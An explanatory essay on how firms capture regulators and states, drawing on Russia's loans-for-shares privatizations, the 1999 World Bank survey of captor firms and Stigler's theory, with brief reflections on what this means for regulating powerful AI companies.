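# How societies lose control of organizations more powerful than their regulators, and what this means for AI firms

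## When is an organization more powerful than its regulator?

In 2000 the eight largest private business groups in Russia took in $62 billion, one and a half times that year's federal budget. The Moscow Times reported the figure in *'Big Eight' Out-Earn the Government*, citing a study by Peter Boone and Denis Rodionov, economists at the investment bank Brunswick UBS Warburg. Together the groups controlled 85 percent of the top 64 privatized companies.

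Governments set rules for companies, inspect them and punish violations. Some organizations grow strong enough to escape this control. Economists and political scientists have studied this mostly as state capture, in which private interests shape laws, policies and institutions to their own advantage. The first research dealt with countries that left communism after 1989, and later work extended it to South Africa, Brazil, South Korea and the United States. The problem is much older than the term. The English East India Company taxed, governed and waged war in India under a royal charter.

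### Why size does not settle the matter

Whether a firm looks bigger than a state depends heavily on what is measured. A company's sales include the cost of everything it bought from other companies, while a country's gross domestic product (GDP) leaves such purchases out. *Are multinationals really bigger than nations?* (de Grauwe and Camerman, 2003) used value added for both and found that the multinationals were surprisingly small. Comparing company revenue with government revenue, as the Russian figure does, is also fairer than comparing sales with GDP. On that basis, 71 of the world's 100 largest revenue collectors in 2016 were firms, according to University of Amsterdam research described in *Of the World's top 100 economic revenue collectors, 29 are states* (Green, 2018). But firms spend most of their revenue on wages, materials and equipment, which leaves little for a contest with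 the government.

The later history of the Russian groups is better evidence. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) defines an oligarch as a businessman who controls enough resources to influence national politics. It found that, of the seven or eight groups that dominated Russia under President Boris Yeltsin in the 1990s, two had not survived the 1998 financial crisis, two had leaders in exile and one had a leader in prison. The prisoner was Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose Menatep group was one of the eight in the Warburg study. He and his partners held stakes worth $24.4 billion in spring 2004, about twice those of the next richest group on Guriev and Rachinsky's list. *Big business in the Russian economy and politics under Putin's rule* (2002), a study by the Warsaw research centre OSW, had already concluded that the business elite lost its political status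 after Yeltsin left office, and that the state still had the means to control the most profitable export industries.

Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, reportedly told the owners that they could keep their property if they stayed out of politics. This was a bargain with a ruler rather than a success for regulation, but it shows that revenue figures leave out the state's power to coerce. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), called this power the one basic resource that a state does not share "with even the mightiest of its citizens". A firm becomes dangerous when it can direct or block that power, and small firms sometimes do this better than large ones. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.

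### From bribing an inspector to rewriting the law

An invented firm, Halden Chemicals, can illustrate the main terms. Halden begins by paying an inspector to overlook a leaking tank. This is administrative corruption, a payment that changes how officials apply an existing rule without changing the rule itself. The size of the payment and the official's rank don't affect the classification. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's 2018 submission to a South African commission of inquiry, puts a small bribe to a traffic policeman in the same category as a large one to a politician who exempts a big firm from a regulation.

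Next, Halden and its competitors gain control of the agency that supervises them, which is called regulatory capture. Their former managers fill its technical committee, and the agency rewrites the leak standard so that every existing plant passes while a newcomer must wait years for a licence.

Halden then pays legislators to change laws beyond those governing the chemical industry. The new laws let a friendly minister choose the judges who hear cases against companies, and permit anonymous donations to election campaigns. This is state capture, and it gives Halden influence over the courts and elections that the public might have used to undo its earlier gains. Researchers use the term "captor firm" for a firm that gives officials private benefits to influence the content of rules.

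The categories overlap. If Halden had bribed the agency to rewrite the leak standard, Hellman and Kaufmann would count that as state capture too, because the bribe would have changed the content of a rule. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) describes the underlying difference as between firms that take the rules as given and firms that shape them.

### Stigler's account of regulatory capture

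Stigler's article is the usual starting point for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He listed four favours industries seek from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices.

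Of these, cash is less attractive than it looks, because existing firms have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracts. Stigler thought this explained the American limits on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Barriers to entry, by contrast, keep the gains among existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

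Stigler argues that voters put up with such arrangements because political decisions bind everyone and everyone has to make them at the same time. A separate vote on each question would cost far too much, so voters give wide discretion to representatives, whom an industry can influence.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. If economic interests explained the limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned one, and also where railroad hauls were long, since trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. Both predictions held. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. States with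 better roads also tended to set looser limits, although this link was statistically weak for six-wheel trucks. The link with road quality fits the theory less neatly, because road damage concerned the general public.

Critics accept much of Stigler's argument but say it claims too much. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, where Stigler taught, put overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two scholars of regulation, questioned the method, a criticism that Dávid-Barrett (2023) takes up in *State capture and development*. Followers of Stigler tend to look for whoever gained from a regulation and assume that the gain was its purpose. Because public policy often has unintended effects, Carpenter and Moss want evidence that the industry meant to shift the policy, acted to do so and thereby caused the result.

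### How the concept widened

The original definition of state capture was narrow. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), which drew on a 1999 survey of firms, used a separate term, "influence", for shaping rules without payment. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (Hellman and Kaufmann, 2001) counted only firms as captors and only illicit private gains to officials as the means of capture.

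Later researchers counted rulers among the captors. Dávid-Barrett thinks accounts of business capturing politics probably always overstated how separate the two were. In Russia, the oligarchs first captured the privatization process, and Putin then used his office to decide which of them would keep benefiting. In South Africa, the Guptas, a business family, gained their hold on the state with the help of President Jacob Zuma, who wanted protection from prosecution over earlier scandals. Ismail (2025), in *Varieties of state capture*, reports that scholars now generally understand capture as close collusion between the state, usually the executive, and a small group of wealthy people outside it. International IDEA's *State capture* (2025) likewise allows for captors inside government, outside it, or both. This is much worse for a regulator than facing a hostile firm, because its own government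 may be working with the firm.

Dávid-Barrett also extends the concept beyond how rules are written to how officials carry them out, and to the courts, auditors, media and civil society groups that could expose abuse.

The other change was to include legal influence. Firms that shape the law can make their own conduct lawful, as Kaufmann points out, so a definition that requires illegality would miss the firms most successful at capture. Samsung, the largest of South Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, is an example. Ismail cites research by the political scientist Jong-sung You, who argues that anti-corruption reforms pushed Samsung away from bribery and towards control of the rules on corporate governance, including tax and inheritance law, to keep the company in the Lee family's hands. Kaufmann's global State Capture Index suggests that capture is more prevalent relative to ordinary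 corruption in rich countries.

Because the wider definition requires neither payment nor illegality, it makes capture harder to distinguish from ordinary lobbying, which every democracy permits. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann themselves wanted reformers to steer firms towards more legitimate forms of influence. Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture therefore matters most when the influence is legal, since there may be no bribe to find.

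### Formal and actual power

An agency can hold every power a legislature can grant and still lose to the firm it supervises. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes formal (*de jure*) power, which constitutions and electoral systems assign, from actual (*de facto*) power, which comes from organization, lobbying, bribery or force.

In one model, a small group of landowners each gain R from low wages. They can spend money on political power, and each unit of money buys φ units of power. They set the labour rules whenever their power exceeds that of the workers, which varies by chance because workers sometimes organize. Democracy adds a fixed amount, η, to the workers' power. Each landowner spends until another unit of money would cost more than it is likely to return. If the landowners spend money under both systems, they spend η/φ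 more in total under democracy. This exactly cancels the workers' gain, so the landowners set the labour rules as often as they would without democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson admit that exact cancellation like this is a special case. Their historical example is the American South, where planters lost the Civil War and their slaves but kept their wealth, education and ability to act together. They soon used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote from freed slaves, and the South's poor, low-wage economy lasted into the 1940s.

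The model is about landowners and workers, so it applies to firms and regulators only by analogy. Still, it gives reason to expect that a firm will respond to a stricter law by spending more on influence, and that the law will do more good if combined with measures that reduce what the firm stands to gain (R) or how much influence its money can buy (φ).

### Four tests of control

Whether a regulator still controls a firm depends, then, on what it can do in practice. Four abilities matter most.

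1. It can see what the firm does. This is harder than it sounds, even for something as basic as ownership. To find out who controlled about 1,700 large Russian firms in 2003, a World Bank project interviewed banks, consultancies and information agencies, and Guriev and Rachinsky describe tracing the results through more than 500 intermediate owners.

2. It can write rules without the firm's consent. Regulators routinely consult firms, and they fail this test only when an objection works as a veto. Russia's government declared in 2000 that joining the World Trade Organization was a priority, which meant lower duties on imported cars. The carmakers campaigned against it and obtained prohibitive tariffs on older foreign cars, and by the time Guriev and Rachinsky wrote, Russia was still not a member.

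3. It can impose a penalty that hurts. The penalty has to outweigh what the firm gained, and the firm has to believe that it will come. Kaufmann cites a study of American commercial banks between 2000 and 2015 in which political influence lowered a bank's chance of facing formal enforcement action at all.

4. It can survive the firm's retaliation. The South African Revenue Service did not. Ismail recounts how Zuma put an ally, Tom Moyane, in charge of it, and how Moyane used false stories about a "rogue unit" to investigate and dismiss senior managers who might have stood in the way. Two commissions of inquiry later found that no such unit had existed. By then the service had lost much of its capacity, and receipts from income tax, corporate tax and customs had fallen.

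A regulator can pass some of these tests and fail others. The revenue service was capable before Moyane arrived, which is probably why it became a target. The attack came from a president with business allies, so the fourth test has to cover retaliation that a firm arranges through politicians as well as retaliation it carries out itself.

Only a few companies can afford the chips, electricity and specialist staff needed to develop the most capable AI models, so a government that falls out with one of these AI firms has few others to turn to. Governments also need these models for defence, administration and other work, and cannot build equivalents themselves. A regulator may depend on a firm's own engineers to understand the models it inspects, and may hesitate to punish a company whose product the rest of the government uses every day.

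## How did rapid privatization create Russia's oligarchs?

The Russian business groups that out-earned their government in 2000 were all young. Private business became legal in the Soviet Union only in the late 1980s. The state had built most of the oilfields, smelters and car plants that made these groups rich. Managers first took control of the firms they ran. A mass privatization programme then made much of that control legal, and in 1995 the government handed over shares in some of its largest companies in return for loans.

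### How managers took over their firms

Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to dismantle central planning in 1987. By 1991 the managers of many enterprises had stopped reporting to the planners and were running their plants for their own profit, as Gloster (2012) recounts in the English High Court judgment *Berezovsky v Abramovich*. The case was a dispute between two oligarchs, Boris Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich, over the oil company Sibneft. The judgment is an unusually detailed source because both men had to explain in court how they had gained control of the company.

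Solnick (1998), in *Stealing the State*, compared the Soviet collapse to a bank run. Depositors leave their money in a bank while they trust it, but rush to withdraw it when they see others doing so, because those who wait may get nothing. Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, had already applied this reasoning to officials. They obeyed as long as they believed that Moscow would punish theft. Gorbachev's reforms gave them more freedom, and some used it to keep the assets they managed. When these officials went unpunished, the others learned that Moscow was weak and that loyalty might leave them with nothing. China gave its local officials even more freedom but had no such run. Solnick argues that this was because Beijing could still monitor its officials and kept its reputation for punishing them, while new mixed forms of ownership made theft less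 attractive.

The run also reached the Communist Youth League, whose branches gained nearly independent budgets in the late 1980s. Its leaders in Moscow moved money into banks and companies, where breakaway branches could not claim it. One was Menatep, the bank Mikhail Khodorkovsky later used to take over the oil company Yukos.

People without Soviet rank could get rich too, because the state freed some prices but still fixed others. Traders made huge profits by buying at fixed prices and selling at market prices. Guriev and Rachinsky trace the first wealth of the younger oligarchs to this period. From 1989 to 1991, Abramovich chaired a cooperative that made plastic toys. By 1994, his companies were trading at least three million tonnes of petroleum products a year.

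Braguinsky (2009), in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, followed the careers of 296 leading tycoons and found that 43 percent came from the privileged Soviet elite. The rest were younger and better educated, and tended to start in businesses that the planned economy had neglected. But most of them later built special relationships with the government too, because property was safe only with political support.

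### How vouchers made their control legal

Anatoly Chubais took charge of Russian privatization in October 1991. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, some of whose ideas went into his programme, described it in *Privatizing Russia* (1993). The reformers wanted to stop politicians from using firms for political ends, such as keeping unneeded workers in their jobs, and expected private owners to resist such pressure. However, managers and workers already controlled the firms in practice, and their lobbies controlled parliament, so the reformers had to buy their consent.

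From October 1992 every Russian could collect a voucher for 25 roubles, about five US cents. Holders could sell their vouchers or exchange them for shares at an auction. By the end of January 1993 Russians had collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers.

Before a firm held its auction, its workers and managers took shares on special terms. Under one option, workers received 25 percent of the shares free, but without votes, and top managers could buy 5 percent cheaply. Under another, workers and managers could together buy a 51 percent stake with full voting rights at 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the firm's assets, which was very cheap after months of high inflation. By July 1993, 77.8 percent of the firms that had registered as joint-stock companies had chosen the majority stake.

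Managers received few shares directly, although many bought more from their employees. Their greatest gain, according to Boycko and colleagues, was that the Russian programme did not impose a large outside shareholder who could supervise them, whereas the Czech programme often did.

Prices at the auctions were very low. Boycko and colleagues calculated from the results up to June 1993 that all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as a single large American company. The most valuable natural-resource firms were not yet on sale, but well-known manufacturers were also valued very low. ZIL, which made trucks and limousines and had 103,000 employees, was valued at $16 million. The engineering firm Uralmash, with 34,000 employees, was valued at $4 million, and Kakha Bendukidze, an outsider who had gathered many vouchers, bought control of it. The managers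 of a hotel in central Moscow disguised the company's name to keep bidders away, presumably so they could buy more of the shares themselves.

Insiders did best at Gazprom, the gas monopoly. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, calculates that the government gave away Gazprom shares worth $2.5 billion at October 1995 prices in exchange for vouchers, including at least $1 billion to managers and workers. Gazprom's chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, arranged the company's rules so that replacing him required a unanimous vote of the board, of which he was a member.

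### How loans for shares worked

The government kept large stakes in oil and metals companies. In spring 1995, a group of bankers led by Vladimir Potanin proposed to lend the government money, with these shares as collateral.

1. Bidders competed to offer the government the largest loan.
2. The winner took a block of shares in a state company as security and managed it while the loan was outstanding.
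3. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit.

The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves. The original plan covered 43 companies, but managers got most of them removed from the list, and some of the rest attracted no bids. Lenders ultimately took stakes in 12 companies for about $800 million.

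Banks ran the auctions, and the winners were often front companies for the bank in charge. Winning bids were just above the minimum. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in the remote Siberian town of Surgut, where the airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

The best-documented case is Sibneft. Abramovich had the idea of merging a state oil producer with a state refinery, and he needed Berezovsky's political connections to get control of the new company. Berezovsky said he persuaded President Yeltsin by promising that Sibneft's money would support a television channel backing the president's re-election. Sibneft was not on the original loans-for-shares list, and the two men lobbied the privatization committee to add it.

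The auction took place on 28 December 1995. The rules required at least two bidders, so Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, agreed to bid slightly less than Berezovsky and Abramovich. Another bidder was disqualified on technical grounds. The most serious rival was Sameko, an aluminium company bidding on behalf of its main creditor, Inkombank. Berezovsky's associate Badri Patarkatsishvili flew to Samara and persuaded Sameko to withdraw by promising to pay its debts to Inkombank. Five minutes before the auction began, he returned with a Sameko representative, who brought written confirmation of the withdrawal. Berezovsky had a second bid of $217 million ready in case the deal fell through. Abramovich knew that they could not pay that much, but an unpaid winning bid would have forced a new auction. Berezovsky and Abramovich won with a bid of $100.3 million.

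Very little of this money was their own. The bank SBS formally lent $97.3 million of it, but cash deposits covered its entire risk. The oil producer and the refinery supplied $80 million of these deposits by borrowing against their future production. Abramovich's trading companies supplied the rest by borrowing against future contracts with the same two firms. In effect, the government was borrowing against the output of companies it still controlled and giving up control of them in return.

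### Why the government agreed

The government was desperate for money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatization in 1995 but had raised only $36 million by September. Treisman thinks it probably could not have kept inflation down without the loans. Parliament had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies, and borrowing against the shares was a way around the ban. Chubais also wanted new managers in these companies, because many of the old ones were diverting assets, running up debts and leaving workers unpaid.

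Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win the presidential election of June 1996 and cancel the deals. The lenders could sell the shares only after the election, so they had a strong interest in keeping Yeltsin in office.

Treisman doubts that the lenders needed the extra incentive to support Yeltsin, because tycoons who had won nothing in the auctions supported him too. The election also does not explain why the government let the repayment deadline pass after Yeltsin had won. Some of the shares had risen a lot, so it could have raised $800 million, repaid the loans and sold the stakes to the highest bidder at a profit. Potanin did become deputy prime minister, but Treisman knew of no concrete allegation of a payoff for the scheme, even though some oligarchs later fell out with the reformers and had every reason to publish one. He guesses that the reformers did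 not dare to fight the lenders because Yeltsin was so ill that summer.

### Did the winners pay too little?

Most early accounts condemned the scheme. The journalist Chrystia Freeland called it a "Faustian bargain" in *Sale of the Century* (2000). In her account, as summarized by Publishers Weekly, former Communist officials and a clique of rich businessmen both opposed the reformers, who chose to ally with the businessmen. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that the new owners stripped the firms of their assets and left them close to bankruptcy.

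Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but disputes most of the rest. Journalists had valued the oil companies by their reserves, ignoring the companies' debts and the risk of a Communist victory. Khodorkovsky said that Yukos owed $3 billion when he bought into it. The investor George Soros reportedly told an associate of Berezovsky that the Sibneft stake was "worth nothing" because the Communists would cancel the auctions. Treisman instead compared what the state finally received with stock market prices, which should reflect debts and risks. The table gives his results for the five best-known companies.

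| Company | Winner | Stake | Loan ($ million) | Discount at October 1995 prices | Discount at August–September 1996 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Khodorkovsky | 45% | 159 | 45% | 46% |
| Sibneft | Berezovsky and Abramovich | 51% | 100 | 16% | 53% |
| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | 170 | 13% | 28% |
| LUKoil | Its own managers | 5% | 35 | 89% | 88% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its own managers | 40% | 88 | 69% | 89% |

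Governments often sell shares below the market price to make sure they find buyers. Treisman cites a study that found an average discount of 34 percent in privatizations across ten emerging markets, so most of the discounts Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin received look fairly ordinary.

This comparison makes the auctions look better than they were. Stock prices in 1995 were for small parcels of shares, whereas the winners of the Sibneft auction gained control of the company, which is normally worth more. The discount also went to people who had helped arrange the result, whereas in an ordinary share sale it goes to anyone who subscribes.

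Treisman also reports that disqualified bidders sometimes tore open their envelopes to reveal far higher offers. The state could not necessarily have collected this money, since some of the bidders may have lacked the cash. Berezovsky's spare bid for Sibneft was a bluff of this kind.

Treisman also found that the Soviet-era managers gained most. At October 1995 prices, the managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz received discounts worth $542 million, compared with $185 million for Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin. The gap was probably smaller, because the Surgutneftegaz winner also had to pay $227 million of the company's tax arrears, which Treisman leaves out of his calculation. Even so, the discount on LUKoil alone was about $342 million.

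The finding corrects the popular picture of a few young bankers looting the state, but it depends on a narrow definition of "oligarch". Treisman uses the word only for outsiders who made their first money in trade and banking. Guriev and Rachinsky also include Soviet-era managers who became owners, such as Vagit Alekperov of LUKoil and Vladimir Bogdanov of Surgutneftegaz. For a regulator, it matters little whether a powerful owner began as a Soviet manager or as a trader.

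### How much the oligarchs came to own

The stakes in the 12 companies were worth $1.5–1.9 billion when the scheme began, or 8–10 percent of the Russian stock market. In 1996 Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the economy. Treisman puts the revenues of their main industrial companies at about 6 percent of GDP and thinks their total holdings could not have exceeded 15 percent.

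Seven years later, ownership was far more concentrated. In the 2003 survey of about 1,700 large firms, Guriev and Rachinsky found that 22 private groups controlled 39 percent of the sample's sales and 42 percent of its employment. The federal government controlled 26 percent of sales, and foreign owners 8 percent.

These figures cover only the largest firms in 45 large sectors, where one would expect to find oligarchs, and those sectors accounted for only 40 percent of Russian employment. But the method understates the groups' control within the sample. A group with 60 percent of a firm's shares was credited with 60 percent of its sales, although it could run the entire firm. When Guriev and Rachinsky instead counted in full every firm in which a group held a majority, the groups' share rose to 43 percent of sales and 47 percent of employment.

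Loans for shares covered only a tenth of a very small stock market, but it helped to create the three largest private fortunes in Russia. Most of the 22 groups won nothing in the auctions, and Treisman points out that only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires on the 2008 *Forbes* list had taken part. Yet on Guriev and Rachinsky's estimates for spring 2004, the three wealthiest groups were those of Khodorkovsky, Abramovich and Potanin, all of whom had gained their main companies through the scheme. Together they held about $48 billion of the roughly $110 billion held by all 22 groups. These estimates are rough, since many of the companies were not actively traded, and much of the wealth came from rises in share prices after the auctions.

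### Did the oligarchs run their companies well?

At first the new owners concentrated on pushing out other shareholders, often by issuing new shares that reduced everyone else's stake. Guriev and Rachinsky note that Khodorkovsky and Potanin were still expropriating outside investors in 1999. Once they had control, they brought in foreign managers and oil-service firms, and their companies grew quickly. From 1999 to 2003, oil output rose by 62 percent at the companies that oligarchs had acquired through loans for shares, by 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, and by only 15 percent at three state-owned companies. Treisman found that the oligarchs' oil companies had been less productive than the others in 1996, so the new owners had not simply picked the best ones. He also found that their accounts showed heavy investment, which is hard to reconcile with Stiglitz's charge that the oligarchs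 stripped assets.

Guriev and Rachinsky compared how much output grew at about 1,000 industrial firms between 2001 and 2002, beyond what changes in workforce and equipment would explain, and allowed for differences between industries and regions. On this measure, firms owned by oligarchs did about 8 percent better than those of other private Russian owners, and foreign-owned firms did about 11 percent better. Oligarch-owned firms had no significant lead in earlier years. Guriev and Rachinsky warn that oligarchs may have bought firms that were about to grow anyway, and that political connections may explain part of the advantage.

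There is good evidence that these companies did better under private owners than similar companies did under the state. That does not justify how the owners were chosen, because LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz also grew fast without outside owners, and nobody can know how Yukos or Sibneft would have done if the government had sold them in an open auction.

### Why nobody stopped the transfer

Treisman's revision still makes one criticism of the scheme, that the government let interested parties carry it out. The people who stood to gain organized the sales, chose which bids to accept and paid rivals to stay away, and no check was strong enough to stop them. Parliament had banned oil privatization, but presidential decrees bypassed the ban. The Moscow Times editorial *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies*, published as the auctions ended, described linked bids just above the minimum price and a rival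 rejected on a technicality. The government promised to prevent banks from both organizing and bidding in future auctions, but refused to reverse those already held. The state audit office did not issue its highly critical report on the Sibneft auction until December 1997, two years after the sale.

Losing bidders had little hope of winning in court. Robert Service, a historian who gave evidence in the Berezovsky case, described Russian courts of the time as "notoriously venal and subject to political manipulation". Sibneft warned foreign investors in 1997 that redress there might be difficult or impossible to obtain. Some of the new owners preferred weak legal protections. *After the Big Bang* (2004) quotes the legal scholar Bernard Black and colleagues, who found that company managers successfully opposed a strong securities commission and tighter rules against self-dealing.

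Speed made all this worse, because ownership changed hands before Russia had courts and regulators that could police it. But the auctions did not have to be rigged, even though the government was rushed and short of money. In 1997 the same government, still short of money, sold a stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest at a very high price, in what Treisman calls a completely honest auction. Potanin won, and Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, a media owner who had wanted the stake, used their newspapers and television channels to attack the reformers who had refused to fix the result.

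## How do firms buy the rules, and why does their hold last?

The Russian auctions show how a few well-connected people won particular companies, but not how common it was for firms to buy rules or how much this harmed everyone else. In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development tried to measure both by interviewing, in person, managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 former communist countries. Most national samples had only 125 to 150 firms, although Hellman and Kaufmann report 550 in Russia and 250 each in Poland and Ukraine.

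### What the 1999 survey asked

Some of the questions were about the effects of other people's bribery. Managers rated how much six practices had affected their business. Four were the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, court decisions in criminal cases and court decisions in commercial cases. The other two were illicit payments to parties and election campaigns, and the central bank's mishandling of funds. Hellman and colleagues scored each country by taking the share of its firms that reported a significant or very significant effect from each practice, then averaging the six shares.

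These scores divided the countries into two groups of eleven. In the high-capture group, which included Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Romania, Latvia and Slovakia, more than a quarter of firms reported a significant effect. The low-capture group included successful reformers such as Poland, Hungary, Estonia and Slovenia, but also Belarus and Uzbekistan, which had reformed very little. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a country was well governed. Hellman and colleagues think that private firms in those two authoritarian states were too weak to capture anything.

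The survey identified captor firms by asking managers about their own payments. Captors were a minority in every country.

### Who the captors were and what they gained

The big state factories left over from communism shaped the rules, but mostly without paying, because they already had close ties to officials. Captors were more often new private firms that had to compete with these factories and lacked their connections. New firms with poorly protected property were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms with better protection, because they were trying to buy for themselves the security that the state failed to give everyone.

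Capture also weakened political pressure for reform. In the most successful reforming countries, new firms drove growth and pressed for further reform, but in high-capture countries such firms had good reason to focus on buying favours instead.

Buying favours seems to have benefited firms mainly in high-capture countries. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, captor firms there grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. In low-capture countries captors had few advantages, and the original analysis found that they did worse than other firms.

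This hurt everyone else. The enterprise sector as a whole grew somewhat less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. Hellman and colleagues estimate the lost growth at about ten percentage points over three years.

An invented example shows how these results fit together. Suppose one firm in ten is a captor and grows by 20 percent over three years, while the other nine grow by 8 percent, so that average growth is 9.2 percent. If firms in a low-capture country grow by 20 percent on average, the captor has grown much faster than its neighbours but no faster than an ordinary firm in the low-capture country. It still has strong reason to defend the system, because giving up its own favours would not move it to the low-capture country.

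### How far to trust the answers

Managers who rated the effect of bought laws were partly guessing about what other firms did. Hellman and colleagues consider these ratings less reliable than managers' reports of their own firms' payments, which they used to estimate captors' growth. But they used the ratings to divide countries into high-capture and low-capture groups, so the main result depends on both kinds of answers.

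Managers may also be gloomier in some countries than in others. Hellman, Jones and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring governance and state capture*, tested for a national tendency to overstate or understate problems and found little sign of one. Their test doesn't address managers who lie about their own bribes. If successful captors hid their bribes, the survey counted them among the other firms and probably understated what captors gained.

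The number of captor firms is also a poor guide to how much of the state they control. Hellman and colleagues point out that a single powerful monopoly could do more damage than many weaker firms bidding against each other.

The growth figures are harder to interpret. Firms already growing fast have more money for bribes, and officials have more reason to demand bribes from them. Comparisons between countries are weaker still, because there were only 22 countries and they differed in many other ways. Georgia, Moldova, Azerbaijan and Croatia, all in the high-capture group, had fought wars on their own territory earlier in the decade. Capture was also less common where civil liberties were stronger, and freer countries may have grown faster for other reasons.

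### Favours written into Russian regional laws

*Laws for Sale* (2005), by Irina Slinko, Evgeny Yakovlev and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, uses legislation rather than managers' opinions to measure the favours firms received. Russia's regions gained wide freedom over economic policy in the 1990s, and many passed laws and regulations that helped particular firms. The three economists used a database of regional legislation from 1992 to 2000 to count the favours given to 978 firms, each of which had been among the five largest in its region at least once. The favours included tax breaks, subsidies, cheap loans, loan guarantees, permission to pay taxes late and gifts of state property. Some regions declared a firm's site a special economic zone.

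The economists measured a firm's political influence as its share of the favours given in its region. To measure how far firms had captured a region, they squared each firm's share and added up the results. A region scored 1 if one firm received every favour, and 0.2 if five firms split the favours equally. The score measures unequal treatment, so a region that helped all its large firms equally would score low however much it gave away.

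*State Capture: From Yeltsin to Putin* (Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya, 2006) summarizes the results. Favoured firms invested more, made higher profits and increased their sales and employment faster than firms without influence. As capture rose, favoured firms did even better, while the sales, investment and productivity of other large firms declined. Small businesses lost part of their share of employment and retail trade. Regional governments collected less tax, and firms owed them more in back taxes.

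However, capture had no detectable effect on a region's total growth, whereas high-capture countries in the 1999 survey grew much more slowly. The Russian comparison is in one way fairer, because all the regions had the same currency, national government and financial crisis. But the favoured firms were among the largest in their regions, so their gains could have hidden the losses of many smaller ones. Both sources support the claim that capture moves money from ordinary firms to favoured ones, but the claim that it slows a whole economy's growth is less certain.

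A law can favour one firm without anyone having paid for it. A governor might rescue a large factory to save jobs before an election. The method also counts a small tax break the same as a huge one and misses any favour that officials granted in secret. It probably works better as a record of who received special treatment than as a measure of corruption.

The effects may also depend on who owns the favoured firm. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2004), in *State Capture and Controlling Owners of Firms*, matched 301 of the firms with their owners. Firms belonging to private owners with interests in more than two regions received 30 percent fewer favours than the average firm, but seemed to make better use of them. A 10 percent increase in such a firm's share of favours went with 5.4 percent growth in profitability and 3.3 percent growth in unpaid taxes. Other firms in the region also suffered more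 when the favoured firms belonged to these owners. Foreign-controlled firms received twice as many favours as the average firm. These results are tentative because the ownership data came from 2003 and the data on favours from 1996 to 2000, and Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya warn that they cannot tell whether favours improved performance or better performance attracted favours.

### Why a stricter law may change little

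Bought laws matter more because the next government can't simply repeal them. Hellman and Kaufmann describe a vicious circle in which captor firms use their influence to block any reform that would remove their advantages. Economists have tried to explain why this circle is so hard to break.

One explanation comes from the Acemoglu–Robinson model, in which landowners respond to democracy by spending more on political power. The same logic applies to a single firm. Suppose a fictional firm, Halden Chemicals, would gain $100 million from a weak safety rule and can spend money on influence to improve its chance of getting it. Parliament then passes a law that strengthens the regulator, so Halden must spend $10 million more for the same chance. Its expected profit is its chance of winning multiplied by $100 million, minus what it spends.

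| Halden spends ($ million) | Chance of winning, old law | Expected profit, old law ($ million) | Chance of winning, new law | Expected profit, new law ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 40 | 20% | 10 |
| 20 | 70% | 50 | 50% | 30 |
| 30 | 78% | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 40 | 80% | 40 | 78% | 38 |

Under the old law, Halden does best by spending $20 million, which gives it a 70 percent chance of winning. Under the new law, it does best by spending $30 million for the same chance. The new law costs Halden an extra $10 million and gives the public no extra protection.

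Now suppose the weak rule is worth only $40 million to Halden, perhaps because courts make it pay for more of the damage from leaks. Under the old law, Halden would spend $10 million and win half the time. Under the new law, its best attempt would be to spend $20 million for a 50 percent chance at $40 million, which would earn it nothing on average. Halden does better to spend nothing and accept a 5 percent chance of winning. Making influence two and a half times as expensive would have the same effect as cutting the prize to $40 million.

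So the stricter law fails when the firm stands to gain a lot and works very well when it stands to gain little. The model assumes that the firm can always find the money and that influence costs the same however much the firm buys, but either assumption can be wrong. For example, a scandal can make politicians refuse a firm's money however much it offers. Still, the example suggests that a law is most likely to fail when the firm expects enormous profits, which is a reason to watch AI firms' spending on lobbying and elections.

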